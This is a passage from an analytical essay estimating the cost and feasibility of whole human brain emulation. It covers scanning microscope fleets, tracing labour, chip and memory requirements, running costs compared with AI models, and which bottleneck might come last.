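The staff numbers are based on technicians cutting the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spending 1.5 to 2.5 hours on each. That is 1.8 million to 3 million hours of work per brain, or 900 to 1,500 people for a year, plus supervisors and quality checkers. Robots could do much of this work, but they would add to the cost. Microscopes also break down. If they ran only 65% of the time, as the Princeton builders assume, the middle fleet would scan one brain every 18 months.

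Fleets of electron microscopes would cost more. At the Princeton price, 16,000 of them would cost $8 billion and 160,000 would cost $80 billion. A fleet of 160,000 of the 61-beam instruments would cost $640 billion and scan one human brain about every six and a half years.

Even the best case in the table adds only ten new people a year. Hanson's thousand templates would take that fleet a century.

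Buying more microscopes speeds up imaging almost without limit, because they can work on different pieces of the same brain at once. Twelve times as many microscopes could finish in a month what would otherwise take a year. The cost per brain need not rise much if the owner has other brains to scan, since each still uses the same number of microscope-years. Buying that many microscopes to scan only one brain would be very expensive.

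More money would speed up the chemistry much less. Fixative has to soak in, gels have to set and swell, and stains have to reach the middle of each block. One block takes four or five days to prepare, even though a technician handles it for only a couple of hours. Preparing a whole brain would probably take several weeks, however many laboratories shared the work.

A laboratory would also need trial scans, however many scanners it bought. Scanning destroys the brain, so using the wrong stains or too coarse a resolution on a human brain would end any chance of emulating that person. A careful laboratory would first scan at least one whole mouse brain, try to run the result, and probably repeat the process after finding mistakes. Each attempt would take months, and more scanners would shorten only the imaging.

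### Tracing and proofreading

In the mouse plan, imaging would cost at most a twentieth as much as correcting the software's tracing errors by hand. Wellcome's report estimated that the corrections would take around 100,000 person-years and, according to Schons, priced them at $7 billion to $21 billion.

The labour estimate works out at roughly three hours per neuron, which may be too low. Schons gives 40 hours per neuron, and at that rate a whole mouse brain would need 1.4 million person-years.

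A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so proofreading one would take over 120 million person-years even at Wellcome's rate. No government or company could hire enough people to do this.

Software has already greatly reduced these numbers. If PATHFINDER cuts the work by a factor of 80 across the whole brain, a mouse brain would take about 1,250 person-years and cost roughly $90 million to $260 million, about as much as imaging it. With the same reduction, a human brain would still take 1.5 million person-years and cost more than $100 billion. Collins and colleagues describe tests in which another program, RoboEM, cost about 400 times less than manual annotation of similar accuracy. In early 2025 they still considered image processing a larger bottleneck than imaging, because no software could trace neurons accurately enough on its own.

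Reconstructing the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In rodents, whose neurons are larger and branch more, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for about $1 billion would require the total cost per neuron to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

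Schons expects software to take over nearly all proofreading within a few years, and reports that many experts agree. This seems likely, given how quickly AI systems have improved at other work that people can check. A laboratory can also store images it cannot yet trace until the software improves, so a shortage of proofreaders would delay the emulations but need not stop anybody from being scanned. Better tracing software could be used on the images of every stored brain at once, whereas a new microscope adds only the scanning capacity of one machine.

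### The cost of one scan

If proofreading were automated, microscopes would probably be the largest expense. Suppose 16,000 light-sheet microscopes last three to five years and together scan one brain a year. The equipment would cost between $560 million and $1.3 billion per brain. Employing 1,000 to 2,000 technicians might add $100 million to $200 million, and chemicals, repairs and data storage would add more. A scan would therefore cost somewhere above $1 billion if the faster optics worked and one round of imaging were enough.

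Electron microscopes would cost much more. Scanning one brain would take 240,000 microscope-years. If each microscope costs $500,000 and lasts five years, the equipment alone would cost $24 billion per brain. This is consistent with the tens of billions of dollars that Schons expects each human wiring map to cost after the first, when laboratories can reuse the microscopes.

Schons reaches the human figures by multiplying mouse costs by 1,000. A first mouse map might cost a few hundred million dollars and each further one tens of millions. But imaging time depends on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the multiplier may be too low for microscope costs. Schons also uses current equipment prices, which may be too high because nobody has yet ordered research microscopes by the thousand. At that scale, the parts for a light-sheet system might cost $50,000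 to $100,000, less than half the current price of a finished one.

### Whose brains could be scanned

Around 60 million people die every year, but far fewer will have agreed to a scan and have brains in good enough condition for one. The fine structure of the brain starts to break down quickly without blood flow, and fixative reaches the whole brain evenly only if technicians can pump it through the blood vessels. Tavakoli and colleagues did this with their mice as part of killing them. A preservation team would need to start work on a person at or very soon after death, so the most suitable subjects would be people whose deaths were expected, perhaps in places that permit assisted dying. Scanning a healthy volunteer would mean killing them, which almost every legal system treats as homicide even if the victim consents.

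Cryonics organisations already store several hundred people, but usually without chemical fixation, and nobody has published a wiring map from one of those brains. Fixing the brain chemically before cooling it is a better method for mapping. In 2018, the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, awarded a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig's brain this way with its synapses apparently intact. The chemicals rule out any return to biological life, so people who hope for that have a reason to refuse the method.

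If even a few hundred preserved brains were usable, a fleet of scanners that scans one brain a year would need centuries to scan them all. The number of willing subjects would therefore not limit scanning until fleets grew much larger.

Preservation could also allow someone who dies in 2030 to have their brain scanned decades later, when the price has fallen. That would create a queue for the microscopes, and a person's place in it might depend on when they died, how much money they left or how badly an employer wanted them.

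### Who makes the microscopes

Most of the world's electron microscopes come from a handful of companies, including Thermo Fisher in the United States, JEOL and Hitachi in Japan, Zeiss in Germany and Tescan in the Czech Republic. Only Zeiss makes the 61-beam instrument, and it also sells a 91-beam version. If scanning human brains depended on such machines, Zeiss would be in a position similar to ASML's.

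Laboratories do not always need to buy new microscopes from manufacturers, however. Researchers built both the $250,000 and the $500,000 electron microscopes by fitting new parts to an old JEOL model. JEOL could not have prevented this by refusing to sell new microscopes, but there would not be enough second-hand ones to build thousands this way.

Light-sheet microscopes would be harder to withhold. Researchers often build their own from lasers, cameras and moving stages, parts that many firms also sell to other industries. One of the fast systems uses a lens developed for inspecting electronics. But Zeiss, Leica, Nikon and Evident make most of the best microscope lenses, and few firms make the most sensitive camera sensors. Even so, more companies supply optical parts than make electron microscopes, so a buyer refused by one supplier could usually find another.

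Microscopes would therefore be a chokepoint only if laboratories could not scan brains by expanding the tissue and using ordinary optics. If they could, manufacturers would have little power over scanning, and scans would be scarce mainly because each brain requires many microscopes and much skilled handling.

Skill is currently scarcer than equipment. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres in the world would image a whole mouse brain, though many more groups could share the software work afterwards. In September 2026, the neuroscientist Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, received funding to make such imaging more widely available. According to the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*, the project will design and build a facility that scientists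 across the United States can use. *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory* (Flavin, 2026) reports that about $16 million of the $19 million goes to Bock and the rest to the University of California San Diego.

Flavin writes that the observatory will map mouse brains, shark eyes and "eventually, the human brain". The last almost certainly means small pieces of human brain. In The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock says the aim is to serve many smaller projects that compare samples, rather than look for another "Mount Everest" to map. The whole grant would buy 38 electron microscopes at $500,000 each. Running nonstop, they could image a mouse brain in under four years and a human brain in nearly 9,000.

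## How many emulations the world's hardware could run

If all the world's AI chips ran only emulations, they could probably run between 700 and 3,500 at human speed. This range assumes a moderately detailed neuron model, and nobody knows whether that is the right level of detail. A much simpler model could raise the number into the millions, while a much more detailed one might mean that all the chips together couldn't run even one emulation at human speed.

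### Estimates from 2008

Engineers measure processing needs in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a computer might model a brain, and two are close to what researchers now discuss. In a spiking neural network, each neuron is a single unit that fires or stays silent. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into compartments (short stretches of its branches) and tracks the electrical state of each.

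| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, ten variables in each | 10²² | 10,000 |

The first processing figure seems to contain an error. Sandberg and Bostrom allow ten operations per connection at each step and 1,000 steps per second. For 10¹⁵ connections, that makes 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the printed figure. The printed figure would be right for 10¹⁴ connections, which is closer to the 100 to 170 trillion synapses that later work assumes. The second figure is ambiguous. It is correct if each compartment needs 1,000 operations at each of 10,000 steps per second, but the table gives 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹.

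Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable", so the results could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction. In this table, emulating the brain in more detail raises the processing requirement 10,000-fold but barely changes the memory requirement.

The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 67 trillion operations per second on this kind of work. The spiking network would need about 15,000 of them and the electrophysiological model about 150 million. Simulating a body and convincing surroundings would take only about ten more chips.

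### Two reference models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out requirements for two models. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as the Eon Systems fly does. Updating such a neuron can take as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The detailed model splits every neuron into five compartments and uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to calculate the ion flow through each. The detailed model's synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly after use.

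The online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale model would need roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). A mouse-scale model would need only 1 to 2 terabytes and about a thousandth of the processing power.

The detailed model is far from an upper limit on the computation needed, since some researchers think an accurate simulation of a neuron might require hundreds of compartments. Both models also leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust whole brain regions at once, and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. Without those synaptic changes, an emulation of the engineer might answer questions about her old projects but could not learn a new one.

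### From operations to chips

The data behind the detailed model give a more exact figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The model runs 10,000 steps per second, and each step takes about eight operations for each of 170 trillion synapses. The synapses account for 98% of the computation, and the 86 billion neurons need the other 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Dividing the total by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 H100s. The chips also have circuits that work much faster than that on the dense tables of numbers that AI systems multiply, but a simulation of the brain's sparse, irregular connections cannot use those circuits.

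In practice, 209,000 chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips would have to read 27 exabytes from memory every second. One H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second, so this would take 9 million H100s. Arranging the data well might reduce that number tenfold, to 900,000.

Nearly all of that reading is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so at more than 99.9% of steps nothing arrives at a given synapse. Between spikes, the synapse's variables decay along a known curve. A program can therefore ignore the synapse until the next spike and then calculate its current state in about 100 operations. For a neuron that fires once a second, this replaces 80,000 operations with 100, an 800-fold saving. At three spikes a second, the saving is about 270-fold.

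Programmers call this event-driven simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to reduce the detailed model's computation by several orders of magnitude, but that estimate looks too high. The voltages inside each neuron change continuously, so the program still has to update every neuron at every step. Those updates take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total cannot fall by more than about 45-fold.

The real saving would probably be smaller still. Each spike has to reach about 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, and these chips handle scattered memory access badly. Many spikes must also travel between chips. Nobody has measured this overhead on tens of thousands of chips. With that overhead, event-driven simulation might save 10-fold to 50-fold.

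Two other adjustments roughly cancel out, because adding long-term learning about doubles the processing required, while storing most numbers at half the usual precision about doubles the chips' speed. With both adjustments and a 25-fold saving from event-driven simulation, the arithmetic for one emulation would need about 9,000 H100s.

### Memory as the final limit

Ignoring a silent synapse reduces computation but not memory use, because the computer still has to store it. With the extra variables for learning, one emulation's state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one emulation would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

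Reducing the requirement to between 10,000 and 40,000 chips takes further assumptions. At half precision, the state shrinks to about 3.5 petabytes, which fills nearly 44,000 chips, or 40,000 with generous rounding. If the variables for learning have to stay at full precision, the state is about 4.5 petabytes and needs 56,000 chips. Deleting enough weak synapses to leave 2 petabytes would reduce the requirement to 25,000 chips, and deleting more to leave 1 petabyte would reduce it to 12,500. Rounding down again gives a middle estimate of 20,000 chips and a low estimate of 10,000.

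Synapses vary widely in strength, so the weakest half might contribute very little. But nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and the low estimate might require deleting up to 90% of synapses. A generic emulation might still work after that. Deleting so many seems riskier for the engineer, since some of her weak synapses may store things she learned recently or rarely thinks about.

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on these numbers. It describes a network run on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100), with every synapse stored individually. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.5 billion synapses. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 54,000 H100s. Synapses could surely be packed more tightly, but this network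 used simple neurons and random wiring, so the number of H100s needed for a detailed emulation seems more likely to be in the upper part of the range than the lower.

Modeling neurons in more detail could make processing the limit again. With 100 compartments per neuron instead of five, updating the neurons alone would take about 46,000 H100s.

Copies of one person could share a little memory. Two copies of the engineer start with the same list of which neuron connects to which, so a chip that held the same part of both brains would need to store that list only once. The list takes up about a fifth of the data, so sharing it could save at most that much, and the saving would shrink as the copies grew different synapses.

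Computers with more memory per processor would also help. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, just enough for one emulation with no synapses deleted. They put the typical price of such a machine at $600 million.

### How fast an emulation could run

At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to finish each step of the simulation. At five times human speed they have 20, and at ten times they have 10. If 20,000 chips simulate one brain, each handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating those neurons takes about 11 microseconds. Ten times human speed is therefore too fast for these chips, and five times leaves only 9 microseconds per step for handling synapses and passing spikes between chips.

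Five times human speed is probably optimistic as well. If neurons fire once a second and each spike makes a chip read and rewrite 64 bytes at every synapse it reaches, the emulation moves about 11 petabytes per second at human speed and 54 at five times that. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes per second, but with data this scattered they might reach only 10% to 30% of that, which is enough for roughly human speed. Deleting synapses would reduce the traffic, but reaching five times human speed would probably require deleting most of them.

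Spreading the brain over more chips would shorten each step at first, until communication took up all the time. At 100 times human speed, each step can last only one microsecond. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network of LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer. Real nerve signals also take time to arrive. The average delay in the paper's model is 76 steps, so the computer can send most spikes long before the receiving neurons need them. But the shortest delay is one step, and spikes with that delay must arrive by the next step.

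Hanson's typical emulation, which runs at a thousand times human speed, could not run on hardware like this. The formula for the number of copies, N = K / (k × v), would still hold up to about five times human speed. An employer with enough chips could run a thousand copies of the engineer, but could not use those chips to run one copy a thousand times faster.

Because memory is the limit, slowing a copy down would not by itself free any chips. To run ten copies at a tenth of human speed on hardware that holds one, the operator would have to run each in turn at full speed and keep the other nine on disk.

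### Dividing up the world's chips

Epoch AI, a research group, found that more than 60 very large data centres together have as much compute as about 12 million H100 chips, or 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a worldwide total equivalent to about 44 million H100s.

The table divides this total by the memory estimates, without rounding the chip counts down. The hourly cost assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

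| State of one emulation | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour | Emulations on all the world's AI chips | On 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petabyte (most synapses deleted) | 12,500 | $25,000 | 3,500 | 35 |
| 2 petabytes (many deleted) | 25,000 | $50,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| 3.5 petabytes (none deleted) | 44,000 | $88,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 petabytes (none deleted, full precision) | 62,500 | $125,000 | 700 | 7 |

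If each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips (a rounded range), running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the world could run 1,100 to 4,400 of them.

The total of 44 million may be too high, because the count of large data centres includes some still under construction. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents and 16 million were operating. Those 16 million could have run about 250 to 1,300 emulations.

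Some of the chips would be unusable because they are too far from enough other chips. Light travels only 30 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond, so each emulation has to run in a single data centre or a tight cluster of data centres. The 60 largest data centres hold an average of about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, enough for 3 to 16 emulations. Most of the world's chips are in smaller centres, and the smallest could not run a single emulation.

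H100-equivalents are also an awkward unit for this purpose because they measure only arithmetic speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, which affect how well they run AI models and matter even more for emulations. A new chip with three times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and twice the memory would count as three H100s in the world total, but could hold only as much of a brain as two.

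The total is growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by Josh You, reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. At 25,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, those chips could run 80 more emulations.

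Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If the whole stock of compute is spread the same way, about 1,270 of the 1,800 emulations in the table's second row could run in the United States and about 180 in China.

### Whether a person could run on a few chips

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is about 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs before any savings. Fifteen H100s could supply it at 67 trillion operations per second each, or one H100 could if the work suited its faster circuits. The world's chips could run 3 million such minds in the first case and 44 million in the second.

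Carlsmith asked how much computing power it takes to match the brain's abilities, which a program very different from an emulation might do. For an emulation of the engineer to need so little computing power, at least two further things would have to be true.

One assumption is that very simple neuron models are enough. Divided equally among the brain's neurons, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives each one less than 12,000 operations per second, while the five-compartment neuron model needs 3.45 million. A leaky integrate-and-fire model could fit, but it would leave almost no computation for the neuron's synapses.

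The second condition seems harder to meet. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, or about one bit for every 18 synapses, while specifying a synapse fully might take 100 bits. The engineer's memories, skills and temperament would have to occupy a tiny fraction of the information in her wiring, and someone would have to identify that fraction.

Researchers might try to do that by distillation, training a compact neural network to imitate a full emulation. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a replacement for each region on its recorded spikes. If they can observe only what the emulation says and does, they will have far less to train on. Copying the next few seconds of her behaviour might be fairly cheap either way. Copying how her opinions change over a decade might require first running the full emulation through many decades, at tens of thousands of dollars an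 hour. The result might also count only as a simulation under the 2008 definition, since it need not reproduce the processes in her brain that cause her behaviour.

### The largest simulations so far

Several groups have run networks about the size of a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes two early ones. The program MONET simulated a human-scale cerebellum on all 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but relatively few of its synapses. The program Compass ran a network with slightly fewer neurons than MONET's but many more synapses on an IBM supercomputer. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the first version of the paper on the Fudan University model, reports a run on 14,012 GPUs. The table compares these with more recent work.

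| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 seconds |
| Fudan University | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 seconds |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | About 15 seconds |
| CerebroSim | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported |

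Storing individual synapses is the hardest part of the memory problem, and the two human-scale models, from Fudan University and CerebroSim, both avoid it. The Fudan software does not store them, as Golosio and colleagues point out. CerebroSim can generate its synapses from random numbers whenever a neuron fires, using the same seed each time so that the connections stay the same. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

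CerebroSim can regenerate its synapses from a seed instead of storing them because its wiring is random within limits that Feng and colleagues took from MRI scans. A real person's synapses can't be regenerated this way, so a computer emulating that person would have to store them all. The method also requires synapses that never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought the biological evidence was too limited to model it reliably across a whole brain.

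CerebroSim also shows that arithmetic speed matters little for this kind of work. It sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of its processors' peak. Most of the engineering went into moving small messages and fetching scattered data. The whole of LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, enough to hold the full state of two to four emulations. It perhaps could not run them at human speed, because most of that is slower, ordinary memory.

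Simulations with more detailed neurons have been much smaller. Feng and colleagues cite a model of a mouse's cortex with 9 million biophysical neurons, which ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, nearly 1,800 times as many.

Simulations of small networks can already run faster than living tissue. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a hardware design called neuroAIx that ran a model of a small cortical circuit at 20 times real time. Nobody has shown that a network that needs thousands of chips can run this fast.

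### Neuromorphic chips

Some companies have designed neuromorphic chips for running spiking networks. These chips keep memory close to the processing circuits and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, so they avoid much of the waste that makes brain models slow on GPUs. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses on one chip. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

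Seventy-five systems the size of Hala Point would have as many neurons as a human brain. Matching the brain's synapses would take more than 1,300, because Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and the human brain has about 2,000.

Neuromorphic chips also work best with simple neuron models. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously, so a chip that saves work by computing only when neurons spike saves less on them. When many densely connected neurons fire at once, tracking the spikes can cancel the savings. If simple models are enough, neuromorphic hardware could make emulations much cheaper than the GPU estimates imply, but manufacturers would still have to build the chips in large numbers, since none of the 44 million H100-equivalents could be converted.

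### Competing with AI for the same chips

Emulations would not get all of the world's AI chips, because the owners rent them to whoever pays most, currently companies running AI systems. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Someone who wanted 1% of the world's AI chips would have to outbid those companies for 440,000 H100-equivalents, which could run between 7 and 35 emulated people.

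At the middle estimate of 20,000 chips, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. If it ran at one to five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulated engineer's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a living engineer's. If the emulation kept all its synapses and ran at human speed, its work would cost over 400 times as much.

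AI systems are cheaper still. A leading AI model uses about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that spent three hours on the same memo at human speed would cost $120,000, over a million times more. The AI estimate leaves out any reasoning the model might write first, but even if the model used 100 times as many tokens, the emulation would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

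The 20,000 H100s that run one emulated engineer could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies. To run the engineer instead, the chips' owner would have to believe that one engineer was worth more than hundreds of AI workers.

At these prices, lenders would have no reason to finance copies of the contract lawyer. The remaining demand comes from people who want a copy of a particular person and would not accept an AI system or anyone else instead.

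At $40,000 an hour, someone who wanted to go on living as an emulation would pay $350 million a year to run continuously at human speed, so only billionaires could afford it for long. If they took turns on the hardware with a thousand others, they would get just under nine hours of experience a year for $350,000.

Medical researchers might be better customers. A laboratory testing a drug on a faithful model of a diseased brain might need to run the model for only an hour or two. That would cost less than many animal experiments, and the laboratory could start every trial from the same brain state.

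A company or government might also want a particular person's judgement because it or the public trusts them. While the person is alive, hiring them is far cheaper. After their death, an emulation might be the only option, but its judgement would depend on the accuracy of the neuron model. Lack of sleep, common drugs and small genetic differences all alter how people think, and a model error of similar size could produce someone who had the dead person's memories but made different decisions.

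AI developers can already learn a good deal about human values by asking living people. This costs much less than learning them from an emulation, as some people hope to do, and it doesn't kill anyone.

Cheaper hardware would help all of these customers. The price of running an emulation at human speed would have to fall 200-fold to match a $200 professional. Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, and at that rate the fall would take 11 years. However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the speed of reading memory has improved only 1.6-fold every two years, compared with threefold for arithmetic.

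Employers would still have little reason to switch to emulations, because AI systems would run on the same cheaper chips. The cost of running AI systems has been falling faster than hardware prices alone would suggest. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

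## Which shortage would come first, and how large the first population would be

The first emulation cannot run until the scan, the neuron model and the hardware are all ready, and two of these may have been improving for years before the third is ready. If the neuron model comes last and chips are already cheap, the first emulation could have thousands of copies within days, but if the hardware comes last, there may be only one copy for some time.

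A large supercomputer already has about enough memory to hold one human brain at a moderate level of neuron detail, but nobody has the brain scan or the neuron model needed to emulate one. Unless emulation needs much more detail than that, hardware will probably not be the last of the three to arrive, and the first population will consist of copies of very few people.

### What each order of arrival would leave unused

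If hardware is the last shortage to end, laboratories will already have the engineer's scan file and a working neuron model, and will be waiting for computers to become affordable. The first project to succeed will probably be the one willing to spend the most, and it will have no money left for a second copy. In a reply to Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), the economist James Miller imagines a group with $300 million that rents computers when demand is low. If it needs only 1,000 hours to prove that the emulation works, it can use about $3 billion worth of hardware. Even then, the emulation might run at a tenth of human speed. Miller expects everybody to see that the price will fall and to have years to prepare.

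If scanning is the last technology to arrive, a neuron model and plenty of hardware will already exist when the first person is scanned. Copies of her could then fill all the hardware that the owners of her file can afford.

The number of people in the first population is harder to predict if the neuron model comes last, because it depends on how many were scanned beforehand. That number would probably be very small, because a scan costs over $1 billion and nobody can be sure which molecules it has to record until the neuron model is finished. Preserving a brain is fairly cheap, so the first population might again come from a handful of templates, with many preserved brains waiting to be scanned.

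*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes and comments on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, repeats the book's point that the order also affects how much warning people get. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers can emulate mice and other small animals while they wait for it, so everyone can see what is coming. A breakthrough in neuroscience, if that is the last obstacle, could come after decades in which the field seemed to have stalled. One comment compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better lockpicks produce nothing useful until the door opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

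### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) is the most explicit attempt to work out the order. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to see how widely the results vary. Sandberg ran this one 100,000 times. Each run has a date for hardware, one for scanning and one for neuroscience, and emulation arrives on the latest of the three.

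| Input | How Sandberg chose its value in each run |
|---|---|
| Detail needed | Centred near the electrophysiology level of the 2008 roadmap, with a spread of about one level |
| Money for hardware | $1 million to $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely |
| Future price of computing | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of past data, so progress eventually levels off |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Some time in the next 30 years |
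| Time needed to develop scanning | Average of 10 years, standard deviation of 10 |
| Time needed for neuroscience | Standard deviation of 30 years, counted from the same start |

If emulation arrives at all, the model gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2064. Emulation arrives by 2053 in a quarter of the successful runs and by 2080 in three quarters. In 20% of all runs, computing levels off before it is good enough for emulation.

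Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computing prices, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and also with exponential curves that never level off.

| Forecast of computing prices | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median date | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 | 20% |
| Nordhaus data | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 | 51% |
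| Exponential curves | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | 2115 | Does not arise |

The Nordhaus result looks odd because hardware fails more often but is less often the last technology to be ready. Presumably the percentages for the last technology cover only successful runs. That would exclude many runs with slow hardware, leaving mostly runs in which hardware was ready early.

Using a different set of past prices changes the hardware share by 24 percentage points, so the split is weak evidence about which shortage to expect. Sandberg says that the shares depend heavily on the model and that the inputs are mostly his own guesses.

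Some of those guesses now look too pessimistic about hardware. The roadmap's figure for the electrophysiology level, 10²² FLOP/s, is about 700 times what Zanichelli and colleagues calculate for their detailed model. The $1 billion upper limit for hardware also looks low, now that AI companies spend far more than that on single data centres.

Sandberg counted only processing power, because he expected computers to have enough memory many years before they were fast enough. On current chips, memory is the tighter limit. He also left out the price of electricity, although in some runs of his model one emulation uses more power than the whole world generated in 2010. Both omissions make hardware look easier to supply than it would be.

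Whether today's hardware is sufficient depends on how much detail an emulation needs. A supercomputer like El Capitan would be enough for a moderately detailed model. Such machines cost about $600 million, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets, so on this estimate the hardware is already available. At the roadmap's electrophysiology level, one emulation would need 150 million H100s, over three times the world's supply, and hardware could easily be the last requirement to be met.

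### Overshoot

Sandberg measures the first population by "overshoot," the number of emulations that a million dollars of hardware could run when emulation first becomes possible. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at that price would be roughly competitive with a human worker.

When hardware comes last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project has just enough money for one emulation. That works out to a thousandth of an emulation per million dollars on a budget of $1 billion, and one emulation per million dollars on a budget of $1 million.

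When scanning or neuroscience comes last, there is no such ceiling. The densest region of Sandberg's chart, which contains half the runs, has overshoots below 1,000. But the top quarter of runs reach several billion, and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶, at which point a million dollars would buy over a million emulations for every person now alive.

Those extremes come from the forecast of computing prices. In the median run, one dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10²⁶ instructions per second. If an instruction is roughly one arithmetic operation, that is about 260,000 times the combined capacity of today's 44 million H100-equivalents. Even at the pessimistic end of Sandberg's 90% range, a dollar buys the equivalent of 19 H100s. Sandberg questions how much weight the most extreme cases deserve, and it seems reasonable to give them almost none.

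Current hardware prices suggest a much smaller overshoot. If a scan and a neuron model appeared tomorrow, $600 million would buy a machine for one emulation, so the overshoot would be about 0.002. That is near the bottom of Sandberg's range for cases in which hardware comes last, even though hardware would have come first here.

The overshoot would grow while researchers worked on the other two inputs. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, about 22 years away. If hardware costs fell tenfold every 4.8 years until then, as memory prices did before 2008, they would drop by a factor of 38,000, and a million dollars would buy enough hardware to run about 60 emulations. If costs fell only 1.6-fold every two years, the recent rate of improvement in memory read speed, a million dollars would buy about a third of the hardware needed for one.

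The same two rates give a rough size for the first population. Today, 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 18 emulations if each needed 25,000 chips. In the late 2040s, hardware worth the same amount could run about 3,000 at the slower rate and nearly 700,000 at the faster one. Both estimates could be too low, because compute owners will probably have spent much more by then, or too high, if the neuron model turns out to need more detail.

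### One scan is not a supply of scans

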